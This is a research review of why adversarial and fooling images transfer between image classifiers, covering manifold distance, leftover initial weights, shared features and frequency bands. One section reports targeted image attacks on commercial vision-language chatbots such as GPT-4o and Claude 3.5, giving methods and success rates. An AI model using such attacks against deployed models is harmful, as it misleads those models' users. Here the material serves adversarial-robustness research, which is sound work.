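Measuring an image's distance from the manifold requires knowing where the manifold is. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) therefore made their own dataset with a program that drew the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts and shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated them. Since every valid image came from known settings, they could search those settings for the valid image closest to any adversarial example.

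The closest valid image was almost always the original letter, so the perturbation pointed almost straight away from the manifold. Stutz and colleagues found the same on EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, where they approximated the manifold near each image with a flat surface through its 50 nearest neighbours.

This result does little to support the idea that noise leaves the manifold, because nearly any direction would give a similar one. In the space of 784-pixel images, a random direction has on average 50/784, or about 6%, of its squared length within a flat 50-dimensional surface, so the part perpendicular to the surface is about 97% as long as the whole. A smooth blob added to a letter might also point mostly away from the manifold. Stutz and colleagues did not compare perturbations by frequency, but their method could do this and could also measure how far smooth and noisy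 fooling images are from valid letters.

They also looked for adversarial examples on the manifold itself. They changed the settings of the letter program, rather than the pixels, until the classifier mislabelled the result. For handwritten characters, they searched the inputs of a generative model, a network trained to draw them. The resulting images had bolder strokes or, in one case, showed an 8 without its tail, and the changes did not look like noise. These examples were harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples.

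Networks trained on more images made fewer errors on both on-manifold adversarial examples and ordinary test images, but their vulnerability to ordinary adversarial examples hardly changed. Stutz and colleagues concluded that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors, like other mistakes on new images. A classifier can therefore get an image wrong even if it lies on the manifold.

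Every image on their manifold also shows some letter, so a fooling image can at best be near the manifold, never on it.

### Searching a generative model of photographs

For full-colour photographs, *Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) searches the inputs of a much larger generative model, the autoencoder from the image generator Stable Diffusion. The autoencoder's encoder compresses an image into a smaller set of numbers, the latent code, and its decoder turns a code back into an image. The attack encodes a photograph and then adjusts the code by gradient steps to make the source model mislabel the decoded image.

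The resulting perturbations had far more of their power at low frequencies than those from attacks that change pixels directly. They also transferred well as non-targeted attacks. With ResNet-50 as the source model, they fooled four transformer-based networks at an average rate of 86.5%, compared with 72.8% for the best older attack.

A search restricted to images that a model of photographs can generate produced low-frequency changes. This is evidence that changes that keep an image close to photographs are low-frequency, but Wu and Fu's premise is the converse, that low-frequency images are close to photographs. The converse does not follow, because cloud noise is low-frequency but not close to photographs.

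The decoder can also produce images that look modified to people. Shaar and colleagues asked eight people whether individual images were original or modified. The participants judged 91.5% of clean photographs to be original, but only 19.0% of the images from the latent attack, about the same as for one of the pixel attacks (19.2%). They judged 57.0% of the images from an older attack that uses a diffusion model to be original. But with ResNet-50 as the source model, that attack's average transfer rate over all the test networks was far lower than the latent attack's.

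Another experiment seems to point the same way, though smaller perturbations could easily account for its result. Smoothing the changes to the latent code every ten steps made the images more faithful to the originals but reduced the average transfer rate from 96.8% to 82.0%. The signal-to-noise ratios that Shaar and colleagues report imply that smoothing also reduced the typical change per pixel value from about 26 out of 255 to about 18.

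Both figures exceed the attack's nominal limit of 16, as does the default version's figure of about 20. The attack can exceed the limit because it penalises larger changes but does not forbid them. An attack that enforced the same limit strictly would be restricted to smaller perturbations, so some of the latent attack's lead may come from the size of its perturbations.

### Whether smooth fooling images depict the target class

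If a smooth fooling image contains an orange shape with five arms, any classifier that has learned to recognise starfish should give it a high starfish score. This would explain both the transfer and the particular label, whereas closeness to photographs in general doesn't explain the label. But if people also recognise a starfish in the image, it isn't a fooling image, and we would expect it to transfer between classifiers as other pictures of starfish do.

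Wu and Fu's methods give some reason to suspect this, since several of them come from feature visualisation, which aims for recognisable pictures.

With enough help, such a search can produce whole scenes. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, generated images with CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP converts a picture or a caption into a list of numbers, its embedding, and matching pairs get similar embeddings. The search starts from a caption, such as one describing a volcanic eruption in Iceland, and adjusts an image until its embedding is close to the caption's. Instead of adjusting the pixels directly, Fort and Whitaker built the image from layers of different resolutions:

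$$I = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh\Big(\sum_r \mathrm{resize}_{224}(P_r)\Big)$$

Here $P_r$ is an $r$ by $r$ pixel picture, with $r$ ranging from 1 to 224. Each picture is enlarged to full size before the sum, and $\tanh$ keeps the final pixel values between 0 and 1.

All the layers change at every step. One value in the 4 by 4 layer controls roughly a 56 by 56 block of the image, so its gradient combines the gradients of about 3,100 pixels. Noise in those gradients largely cancels out while a trend across the block adds up, so broad shapes grow quickly. The search could still produce static through the finest layer, much as it could with the scaled Fourier basis.

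At each step, they also averaged over 32 copies of the image with random shifts and added noise, and over three versions of CLIP. After 100 steps, the results were recognisable scenes with a power spectrum close to $1/f^2$. When they optimised the pixels directly, they got noise. Adding the shifts, the noise and the extra versions of CLIP gave the image some structure, but it became a coherent scene only when they also used the layers.

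Fort and Whitaker conclude that the layers keep the search on the natural image manifold. They base this on the images' appearance and spectrum, but the spectrum alone cannot establish it. Their method also used captions, which can specify a scene in much more detail than Wu and Fu's single class, "starfish". They did not test whether other networks recognised the images. Their work makes it plausible that Wu and Fu's restrictions brought starfish features into the images, but doesn't show that this happened. One could test this by asking people to pick each image's class from a list, then comparing transfer rates between equally smooth images that people did and did not recognise.

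### Target content in attacks on commercial models

Some indirect evidence comes from targeted attacks on commercial vision-language models (chatbots that accept images). These attacks alter a photograph slightly so that the chatbot describes a different, chosen picture. In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) examined failed attempts by older attacks and found that the perturbations were spread almost uniformly and showed no clear content from the target picture. Some of the chatbots' answers were vague, with words such as "blurry" or "abstract".

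Their own method, M-Attack, takes a random crop of the altered photograph at each step, enlarges it, and moves its embedding towards the target picture's on three versions of CLIP. This concentrates recognisable details of the target in parts of the perturbation. The attack succeeded in 95% of cases on GPT-4o, 78% on Gemini 2.0 and 29% on Claude 3.5, compared with 42%, 48% and 23% for the best older attack. An attack counted as successful if the chatbot's descriptions of the altered photograph and the target were moderately similar, which is a fairly loose criterion. On GPT-4o, 13% of the descriptions included every keyword for the target picture.

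Li and colleagues attribute the improvement to clearer content, but their experiment does not isolate that effect. Random cropping also selects for perturbations that still work after a transformation, so stability may account for part of the gain. Using several source models also matters, since success fell by about 40% with only one.

Their results count against two simpler explanations. Matching the whole altered photograph to the whole target, without crops, gave the closest embeddings on the source models but the worst transfer, so closeness in those models' features was a poor guide to transfer. Coarse shapes were not enough either, since two of the older attacks produced rough shapes without fine detail and transferred less well than M-Attack.

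Later work also links target content to success. The attack in *SGHA-Attack* (2026) uses the target's meaning to guide the search. It made Claude 3.5 describe the target in 26% of cases, compared with 7% for M-Attack in the same test. The 7% is far below the 29% that Li and colleagues reported, so these rates depend heavily on the test conditions.

The way researchers define success also favours content. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), for instance, an attack succeeds if the response reflects the target's meaning instead of the original's, so a perturbation that visibly contains parts of the target has an advantage. In one example from *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026), an attack altered a picture of a camera to resemble a street scene. The chatbots described buses, pedestrians and shopfronts, but some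 also mentioned composite or distorted visuals. Those answers suggest that the altered picture contained a faint but recognisable street, and that the chatbots were partly describing what was there.

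## Whether training on natural images makes classifiers agree about them

Wu and Fu's speculation is right only if classifiers that agree about photographs also agree about smooth fooling images but not about noise. In simple networks, training can produce this pattern by leaving the weights for fine detail at their random initial values. But experiments on convolutional networks fit this mechanism poorly and suggest that separately trained networks also share some high-frequency features.

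The version of the preprint by Wujunde doesn't explain how training on photographs would affect the label of an image that isn't one.

### Wide margins and agreement between networks

"Robust" could mean that a classifier's boundaries are far from photographs (the margin reading) or that different classifiers have their boundaries in the same places (the agreement reading).

Transfer depends directly on whether classifiers agree about an image, not on how wide their margins are. Suppose a starfish fooling image lies 10 units from a photograph of a sunset, and the starfish region in that direction begins 8 units from the photograph on VGG19 but 12 units away on ResNet-50. Both margins are wide, but only VGG19 labels the image a starfish, so it doesn't transfer. If the region instead began at 0.8 units on one network and 0.9 on the other, an image 1 unit away in the same direction would transfer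 despite the narrow margins.

Wide margins also limit how close a fooling image can be to photographs. A network labels every image within a sunset photograph's margin "sunset", so a fooling image that it labels "starfish" has to lie outside that margin.

Margin and agreement can move in opposite directions. Adversarial training widens margins, yet Lei and colleagues found that it made repeated training runs disagree more often. Somepalli and colleagues provide some evidence that training on natural images makes classifiers agree about them, since their networks agreed less about blends of photographs than their accuracy on real photographs would imply. But that comparison doesn't show how training produces the agreement.

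### Weights that training never changes

The best candidate for a mechanism comes from networks with a fully connected first layer, in which every unit has a separate weight for every pixel value. A unit with weights $w$ computes $w \cdot x$ for an image $x$. By the chain rule, the gradient of the training error with respect to $w$ is a number times $x$, so each training step adds a multiple of a training image to the weights. After $T$ steps of plain gradient descent,

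$$w(T) = w(0) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t x_t$$

where $x_t$ is the image used at step $t$ and $c_t$ is a number that depends on the error at that step.

Now take a direction $v$ at right angles to every training image, so that $v \cdot x_t = 0$ for all of them. Then

$$v \cdot w(T) = v \cdot w(0)$$

The unit's response to $v$ stays at its random initial value however long training lasts. A second network that starts from different random weights has an unrelated response to $v$, even if it trains on the same images. The linear models A and B had random high-frequency weights by assumption, and real networks could acquire such weights this way.

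Photographs vary at least slightly in every direction, so real weights never stay completely fixed. To see what happens to a direction of small variance, consider a linear model that gradient descent trains on squared error in very small steps. If the images have variance $\lambda$ along a direction that is uncorrelated with the others, and $w^*$ is the best weight for it, then

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\lambda\,(w - w^*), \qquad w(t) = w^* + \big(w(0) - w^*\big)e^{-\lambda t}$$

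Here $t$ is the number of steps multiplied by the step size. Two models that train on the same images have the same $w^*$, so their weights differ only by what remains of their initial values, and that difference shrinks by the factor $e^{-\lambda t}$. If the variance follows the $1/f^2$ law and equals 1 at the lowest frequency, the remaining fraction is as follows:

| Frequency (cycles per picture) | Variance | Initial weight left at $t = 10$ | Initial weight left at $t = 1{,}000$ |
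|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.005% | almost 0% |
| 2 | 1/4 | 8% | almost 0% |
| 8 | 1/64 | 86% | under 0.001% |
| 32 | 1/1,024 | 99% | 38% |

At time 10, the two models respond almost identically to the broadest patterns, but each keeps nearly all of its initial response to patterns at 32 cycles. Wu and Fu's premise requires this situation, and the power spectrum of photographs is enough to produce it. By time 1,000, the models also agree at 8 cycles. Longer training extends the agreement to higher frequencies, and long enough training would make the models agree at every frequency.

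### Networks trained on low-dimensional data

In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) proved how unchanged weights affect a nonlinear network. The network has one fully connected hidden layer of $m$ ReLU units, and training changes only the weights from the input to that layer. All the training images lie in a linear subspace of the $d$-dimensional image space, leaving $\ell$ directions perpendicular to the data.

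Since the weights in those $\ell$ directions never change, they contribute to the gradient of the network's output at every image in the subspace. If $k$ of the units are active for an image, the part of the gradient at right angles to the data almost always has a length of at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}$$

If half the units are active and 90% of the directions are at right angles to the data, this is about 0.47. The output for the images closest to the decision boundary grows only slowly with $d$, while an image with values of magnitude around 1 has a norm of about $\sqrt{d}$. A step much shorter than the image's norm can therefore change the label.

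A large gradient doesn't guarantee this, because the slope could flatten along the way. Melamed and colleagues therefore proved separately that, when $\ell$ is sufficiently larger than the number of hidden units, a single direction works for every image in the subspace, though the step length needed varies between images. They construct the direction by adding and subtracting the leftover initial weights of all the units, with signs that depend on the output layer.

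Their theorems concern one network at a time, but they suggest that a perturbation made for one network would have little effect on another that was initialized independently. Each network's universal direction is a sum of its own random initial weights, so the two networks' directions are unrelated. If the space orthogonal to the data has 700 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between these directions is typically about 0.04.

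This supports the agreement reading over the margin reading. The boundary is close to the training images in directions that training ignores, so training pushes the boundary away from the images only in directions where the images contain something for the network to learn.

The effect also depends on the size of the network's initial weights. Melamed and colleagues showed that smaller initial weights shrink the leftover gradient in proportion. They trained a three-layer network on points from a sphere and on MNIST digits reduced to 32 dimensions. Smaller initial weights moved the boundary further away at right angles to the data but had almost no effect on distances within the data's own directions.

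Weight decay, a common technique that shrinks all weights slightly at every step, has a similar effect. After $T$ steps of size $\eta$ with decay strength $\mu$, it multiplies the leftover weights by $(1 - \eta\mu)^T$. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\mu = 0.0005$, they shrink to less than 1% of their original size after 100,000 steps. Adam also breaks the rule that weights change only along training images, because it rescales each coordinate.

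Real image collections only roughly meet the assumption of a flat subspace. Melamed and colleagues calculated that 216 of the 3,072 directions account for 95% of the variance in CIFAR-10. The photographs still vary a little in the other 2,856, so the weights in those directions behave like those in the table above rather than those in the theorem.

### Why convolutions weaken the mechanism

VGG19 and Wu and Fu's four named test networks begin with convolutions, which the theorems don't cover. Melamed and colleagues mention them as a direction for future work. A kernel in VGG19's first layer covers three by three pixels and has 27 weights, three per pixel. Each training step adds a combination of image patches to the kernel, and a single photograph supplies about 50,000 patches. A kernel weight could stay unchanged only if there were a pattern of 27 values that no patch of any photograph contains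 even slightly.

The variances of different patterns also span a much narrower range in small patches than in whole images. In a row of three pixels where neighbours have a correlation of 0.9 and the two ends have a correlation of 0.85, the finest pattern (bright, dark, bright) has about 1/33 of the variance of uniform brightness. For whole images, the variance at 32 cycles per picture was 1/1,024 of the variance at one cycle. Training therefore reaches the finest pattern far more easily in a patch than in a whole image.

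A convolutional network also uses the same kernel for all frequencies. When training on photographs changes the kernel's response to a broad shape, it usually changes the kernel's response to fine stripes too, even if the photographs contain no fine stripes.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues kept only the lowest-frequency quarter of the cosine patterns in the CIFAR-10 photographs, then trained a DenseNet-121 on the blurred images. The network should have been sensitive to high frequencies if it had kept its initial weights for them, but its margins there were large, so it took a large high-frequency change to alter its classification.

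Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also took a network trained on the ordinary photographs, which had boundaries in the high frequencies, and trained it for a few more passes on the blurred images with a small learning rate. Those boundaries disappeared. In a fully connected first layer, training on images with no high frequencies could not have changed the weights for those frequencies, except through a little weight decay. They conclude that networks can keep a boundary only while they train on features that support it.

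The mechanism might still operate deeper in a network. VGG19 has a fully connected layer near its output that takes 25,088 activations as input, and each training step adds combinations of the activations that photographs produce to the layer's weights. A noise image might produce activations in directions where photographs hardly vary, and the layer's response to them would depend partly on chance. The blurred-image experiment makes this less likely for high-frequency noise, but DenseNet-121 has no large layer of this kind.

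One could test this explanation by training two copies of VGG19 from the same initial weights, with the photographs in a different order, and two more from different initial weights. If noise images are specific to one network because of what remains of its initial weights after training, they should transfer much better between the first pair. Sharing initial weights would probably also make the learned features more similar, so the experiment should include smooth fooling images to check whether transfer improves more for noise images.

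### What agreement on the data implies nearby

In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) proved that two classifiers that agree on nearly all natural images, for whatever reason, must share adversarial perturbations.

They assume that natural images come from a generative model $g$, which turns a list $z$ of random numbers, each drawn from a normal distribution, into an image. They also assume that $g$ is smooth, so a small change in $z$ changes the image only slightly. In the simplest case, moving $z by a distance $r$ moves the image by at most $Lr$, where $L$ is a fixed constant.

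Suppose that two classifiers disagree on at most a fraction $\delta$ of the generated images, and that no class is too common. Then, with a probability of at least

$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\; e^{-\eta^2/2L^2} - 2\delta$$

a random generated image has a perturbation of length at most $\eta$ that changes the label on both classifiers. For example, if they disagree on 5% of images and $\eta = 3L$, at least 89% of images have a shared perturbation. With $L = 1$ and lists of 1,000 numbers, its length is at most about a tenth of a typical image's norm.

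Because dogs are not too common and the two classifiers mostly agree, the lists $z$ for which neither classifier outputs "dog" have at least half of the total probability. In a bell-curve distribution of any dimension, at least 97.7% of points lie within a distance of 2 of any set that has half the probability. So nearly every image that both classifiers label "dog" is a short distance from another image from the generator that neither labels "dog".

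This theorem gives Wu and Fu some support, since it shows that images on an idealised manifold can fool two classifiers at once. The support is limited because the theorem covers only non-targeted changes, so one classifier may change its label to "cat" while the other changes to "sofa". The theorem also shows only that a shared perturbation exists, not that a search on one classifier would find it, and it doesn't compare smooth images with noise.

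The result counts against the margin reading. If natural images come from a smooth generator with many inputs, every classifier has boundaries close to most of them, however it was trained, so no classifier can keep a wide margin around most photographs. Fawzi and colleagues note, however, that real photographs may not come from such a generator.

In another of their constructions, a classifier first replaces any input with the nearest image the generator can produce, then labels that image. If two classifiers both did this, they could disagree about a fooling image only if they disagreed about its nearest natural image. Agreement about photographs would then extend to other images, but ordinary networks don't have this step.

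### High-frequency features that networks share

The leftover-weights mechanism assumes that networks learn little from fine detail. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) measured how much they can learn from it by training and testing networks on heavily filtered ImageNet photographs. Photographs with only low frequencies left looked like blobs of colour, but a network still labelled over 30% of them correctly. A network could exceed 50% when only high frequencies were left, even though those photographs were nearly invisible to people.

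*High Frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) also splits images into low-frequency and high-frequency parts at a chosen radius in the Fourier transform. It argues that convolutional networks exploit the high-frequency part, which makes the way they generalise seem unintuitive to people.

If fine detail predicts labels, training on the same photographs encourages networks to respond to it in the same way. This weakens the agreement reading, which depends on networks agreeing about smooth images and disagreeing about noise. The experiments on filtered photographs show that high frequencies contain useful information, but not that two networks extract it in the same way.

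Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that networks do share such information, and that this is why adversarial examples transfer. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. For a problem with two classes, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

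$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0$$

It is robust if it stays useful when an attacker makes the worst allowed change $\delta$ to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0$$

A useful, non-robust feature predicts the label on ordinary photographs but fails under small perturbations. Standard training rewards features only for predicting the label, so networks learn non-robust features along with robust ones. A perturbation that changes a non-robust feature will affect every network that has learned it.

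Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such features exist by building a training set that looks mislabelled. For each photograph, they picked a target class, altered the photograph slightly so that a standard network output that class, and relabelled it as that class. A photograph of a dog might be altered towards "cat" and labelled "cat", though a person would still see only a dog. When the target classes are random, the visible contents of the photographs have almost no relation to the labels.

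A new network trained on this set still had good accuracy on ordinary, correctly labelled test photographs. The perturbations were the only place it could have learned to recognise real cats, so they must have contained patterns that also occur in real cats. The new network learned these patterns from scratch, so they can't have been peculiar to the network that produced the perturbations. In a related experiment, Ilyas and colleagues got the same results when they trained networks with a different architecture from the one used to construct the images.

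Despite its title, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) says that one theory explains well both why adversarial examples exist and why they transfer between classifiers. The theory is that classifiers learn features from their training data that are predictive but easily changed by small perturbations.

Shared non-robust features are a rival explanation to Wu and Fu's. On this account, an image transfers when it contains patterns that predict the target class in the training data, whether or not it lies near photographs. Such features aren't necessarily high-frequency, since a faint, broad gradient of colour could be a non-robust feature if a small perturbation can reverse it.

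But the account does not easily explain the images that Wu and Fu made by unrestricted gradient ascent. If VGG19 and ResNet-50 share high-frequency features, a search that raises VGG19's starfish score should add some of them to the image. Yet only 1% or 2% of the images transferred. Either the networks shared few features of this kind, or other patterns specific to VGG19 made up most of each image. Ilyas and colleagues allow for such patterns, and mention that Nakkiran had constructed adversarial examples that use no useful features.

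The linear model shows how shared and private patterns can coexist. Suppose that every high-frequency direction has a variance of 1/1,024, and that 20 of them each have a correlation of 0.1 with the label, which is scaled to variance 1, while the rest don't help predict it. The best weight for each useful direction is then $0.1/\sqrt{1/1{,}024} = 3.2$. Suppose also that the squares of the random initial high-frequency weights sum to 1.

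At time 10, the learned weights make up about 2% of the squared length of all the high-frequency weights. Gradient ascent on this model would produce noise that is almost entirely private to it, even though it has begun to learn the features that every other model learns. At time 1,000, the learned weights make up more than 99%, and nearly all of the noise would be shared across models.

For noise to transfer, useful high-frequency features therefore have to outweigh what chance contributes. This calculation assumes that the chance contribution comes from leftover initial weights, which may be wrong for convolutional networks, but the shared weights would also have to outweigh private weights from any other source.

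### How close the boundary is at each frequency

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues searched for the smallest change to ImageNet test photographs that flipped a classifier's label, using only a narrow band of cosine patterns at a time. For a ResNet-50, the size of this change, called the margin, was small at low frequencies and large at high ones. This is the opposite of what the margin reading implies, since on that reading boundaries should be far from photographs, at least in the directions in which photographs vary most. A small network on MNIST showed the same pattern as the ResNet-50, while the margins of a DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10 were fairly even across frequencies.

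They explain these profiles by the directions in which the classes differ. A network needs a boundary along those directions, so its margins are smallest there. To check whether the data or the architecture caused the pattern, they swapped the low and high frequencies of every training image and trained new networks on the altered images. On ImageNet and MNIST, the small margins moved to the high frequencies, though the new profile did not exactly mirror the old one.

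This contradicts the margin reading but is consistent with the agreement reading. Networks trained on the same photographs should learn the same informative directions and place their decision boundaries across them. The boundaries in low-frequency directions could then be both close to photographs and in similar places in every network.

Large margins in each narrow band also don't rule out high-frequency attacks. The spectrum of a 224 by 224 pixel image divides into 784 blocks of 8 by 8 cosine patterns. If a network were linear and equally sensitive to every block, its margin within any one block would be 28 times its margin across the whole spectrum. A search over the whole spectrum may therefore find a much shorter path to the boundary.

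Yin and colleagues measured sensitivity differently and got a result that seems to conflict. They added one wave pattern at a time to test photographs, at a fixed strength, and recorded the network's error rate. A Fourier heat map plots the error rate for every pattern. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, networks with standard training made many mistakes at all but the lowest frequencies. On ImageNet, the wave changed each pixel value by an average of about 7% of the full range, and some patterns raised the error rate above 90%.

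The results conflict at least partly because the two teams measured different things. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues searched for the worst combination of patterns within a band, while Yin and colleagues added a single pattern with a random sign in each colour channel. A network can withstand most smooth changes, such as a gentle shift in brightness, and still have a decision boundary nearby in one smooth direction. The ImageNet heat maps also stop at about 31 cycles per picture, well below the highest frequencies at which Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found large margins.

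The heat maps give the margin reading some support if "robust" means robust to arbitrary smooth changes rather than the worst ones. But each map shows only one network's error rate. If two networks each misclassify 80% of photographs with a certain wave pattern, the maps don't show whether they make the same mistakes.

Another experiment by Yin and colleagues suggests that training a network on one kind of image may not protect it on others with a similar spectrum. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 photographs with added random noise that had the same average strength at each frequency as the effect of fog. The network became more robust to low-frequency wave patterns but worse at recognising photographs in simulated fog. In the heaviest fog, its accuracy was 46%, compared with 74% for a network with standard training. Likewise, training on photographs may not make a network any more robust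 to smooth fooling images with the same spectrum as photographs.

Researchers could use the frequency exchange to test Wu and Fu's premise directly. They would train VGG19 and ResNet-50 on the exchanged photographs, in which fine patterns have the most power, and make both kinds of fooling image on the new VGG19. If the training data determine which images transfer, the high-frequency images should now transfer to the new ResNet-50 and the smooth ones should not. If the smooth images still transfer better, the architecture is a more likely cause.

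### Networks trained on filtered photographs

In *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness*, Bernhard, Moellic and colleagues (2021) changed the frequencies in the training data and then measured transfer. They used CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Small ImageNet (224-pixel photographs that they had sorted into ten broad classes). For each dataset, they trained an ordinary network, several networks on photographs without high frequencies and several on photographs without low frequencies. Each filtered network kept its filter as a first step, so the removed frequencies could not affect it after training either.

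They then made adversarial examples with a non-targeted attack that changed each pixel value by at most 3% of the full range. They tested examples made for the ordinary network on the filtered networks, and vice versa.

The networks given only high frequencies correctly labelled only about 10% of the ordinary network's adversarial examples on CIFAR-10, 20% on SVHN and 50% on Small ImageNet, and these figures barely changed with the strength of the filter. The filter had removed the low-frequency part of every perturbation, so the high-frequency part must have caused the errors, except on photographs that the networks would have mislabelled anyway. This is evidence against the agreement reading, because it suggests that separately trained networks share many high-frequency features.

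The effect was weakest on Small ImageNet, the dataset closest to the images Wu and Fu used. Adversarial examples from the high-frequency networks also transferred less well to the ordinary network as the filter removed more of the low frequencies. On Small ImageNet, they transferred poorly even with a weak filter. An ordinary network may share high-frequency features with other networks and still rely mainly on something else.

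The results from the networks that saw only low frequencies seem to go against Wu and Fu. The more detail the filter removed, the less well adversarial examples transferred between these networks and the ordinary one, in both directions. On CIFAR-10, perturbations from one of the low-frequency networks had most of their power at low frequencies, while those from the ordinary network were spread across the spectrum. So smooth perturbations seem to have transferred less well than broad-spectrum ones.

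Bernhard and colleagues conclude that the features an ordinary network shares with a low-frequency one are mostly robust, so a perturbation of 3% is too weak to reverse them. This would fit Wu and Fu's results quite well. A search for fooling images has no limit on how much it can change each pixel, so it could produce even robust features at full strength. On this view, smooth fooling images transfer because they contain robust features that all the networks learned, and their distance from photographs may not matter.

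Relying on low frequencies doesn't always widen the margin. Bernhard and colleagues trained more networks with a penalty for giving a photograph and its blurred copy different scores. On SVHN, where most of the information is at low frequencies, the best of these networks labelled 41% of photographs correctly under a strong attack. With the same penalty, accuracy was 0% on CIFAR-10 and Small ImageNet. Penalising score changes under both blurring and the removal of low frequencies raised it to as much as 12% on CIFAR-10 and 36% on Small ImageNet, so the margin depended on which frequencies held each dataset's information.

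### Training for a different task

The training task, as well as the photographs, influences which frequencies a network relies on. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, compared three classifiers for CIFAR-10. One had standard training and another had adversarial training. The third used a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images. They left that network unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on its internal activations.

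Adversarial perturbations made on each classifier showed which frequencies it was sensitive to. The diffusion-based classifier was less sensitive to high frequencies than the standard one and resembled the adversarially trained one, even though it had not been trained on adversarial examples. It also withstood small perturbations better than the standard classifier, but needed adversarial training to be competitive against larger ones.

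Earlier work on adversarial training showed that networks trained on the same photographs can be sensitive to different frequencies. Yin and colleagues found that adversarial training and adding random noise to the training images both make networks much more robust at high frequencies and slightly less robust at the lowest. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that adversarial training widened margins most at high frequencies, even though the perturbations used in training on CIFAR-10 were mostly low-frequency.

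The diffusion model was trained on noisy images, so Huang and colleagues tested whether the noise alone explained its features. They trained the same kind of network to classify noisy images instead of cleaning them, then used the activations of each version to guide the adversarial training of another classifier. That classifier labelled 64.1% of photographs correctly under attack when guided by the diffusion model, and 62.6% when guided by the noisy-image classifier. The second figure was lower than with no guide, and sensitivity to middle and high frequencies increased.

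These comparisons concern the margins of single classifiers, so they don't show whether two diffusion-based classifiers would agree about a fooling image. But they do count against Wu and Fu's stated reason for the premise, because if a network's sensitivity to fine detail came simply from training on photographs, changing the task would not have altered it so much.

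## Whether low-frequency perturbations of real photographs also transfer better

Most experiments on frequency and transfer use adversarial examples, which are photographs changed only slightly. In these experiments, low-frequency perturbations clearly transfer better to networks with defences, but have no clear advantage between ordinary networks like the four Wu and Fu named.

Perturbing a real photograph differs from making a fooling image because the size of the change is limited. A common limit is 16/255, so no pixel value may change by more than 16 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, or about 6% of the range. An image of 224 by 224 pixels can then move at most 24 units, while two unrelated photographs are typically 137 units apart. A perturbation within this limit can add only a faint version of the large orange shape that a fooling image can contain.

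### Perturbations from a single frequency band

Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) made the most careful comparison in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*. They used the cosine transform to restrict an attack to part of the spectrum. Each colour channel of their 299-pixel-wide photographs has 89,401 cosine patterns. At one setting, an attack could use 16,384 of them (18%), taken from the lowest frequencies, the highest, a middle band or a random selection. Another version used them all. They ran the attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with perturbations limited to 16/255 for non-targeted attacks and 32/255 for targeted ones.

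The test models included NASNet, an undefended network that was among the most accurate of its time, and an Inception-ResNet network with adversarial training. Sharma and colleagues also tested the Inception-ResNet with one of four filters in front of it, each taken from one of the top four defences in a 2017 competition at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The filters were a trained denoiser, random resizing and padding, a set of shifts and rotations, and median smoothing, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood.

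The low band did better than the high, middle and random bands in all the main comparisons. Its performance against unrestricted perturbations depended on the test:

| Test | Low band compared with unrestricted perturbations |
|---|---|
| Attack on NASNet, made on NASNet itself | Worse |
| Non-targeted transfer to NASNet from undefended networks | No better |
| Attack on the adversarially trained network, made on that network | Better in short or targeted searches, similar in longer non-targeted ones |
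| The same attack with a filter added afterwards | Much better |
| Non-targeted transfer to defended networks | Much better |
| Targeted transfer to defended networks | Both failed |

The gains came from the low frequencies, not from the smaller search space. Any restriction on the patterns an attack can use might improve transfer, because it leaves fewer ways to exploit the source model's peculiarities. But restricting the attack to the high or middle band, each with as many patterns as the low band, did not bring the same gains. Blurring the perturbation, or shrinking and re-enlarging it, gave results like those of the low band.

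The low-frequency attack fooled defended networks about as often as undefended ones, while the unrestricted attack was much weaker against defended networks. Sharma and colleagues infer that adversarial training removes vulnerabilities mainly outside the low-frequency band, which fits Yin and colleagues' finding that it improves robustness mostly at high frequencies. Sharma's group could not tell whether low-frequency robustness is inherently hard to achieve or whether training rarely includes smooth perturbations.

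Several of the filters remove fine noise before the image reaches the network. Low-frequency perturbations succeeded as often with the denoiser as without it. A smooth perturbation can survive such a filter whether or not two networks have similar decision boundaries, so these results provide little evidence for or against Wu and Fu's explanation.

Restricting perturbations to low frequencies brought no advantage in transfer between undefended networks, which is the result relevant to Wu and Fu. Removing the high frequencies should have helped if they were mostly noise specific to the source model, but it didn't. This doesn't show that high frequencies alone transfer as well as low ones, because an unrestricted perturbation can contain both.

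The two linear models from earlier, which share their low-frequency weight but not all their high-frequency ones, give an idea of how much high-frequency structure the networks would have to share. A perturbation of length $r$ along the smooth coordinate raises the target score by $r$ on both models. One that follows model A's full gradient raises model B's score by an average of

$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{5}}\,\big(1 + 4(2q-1)\big)$$

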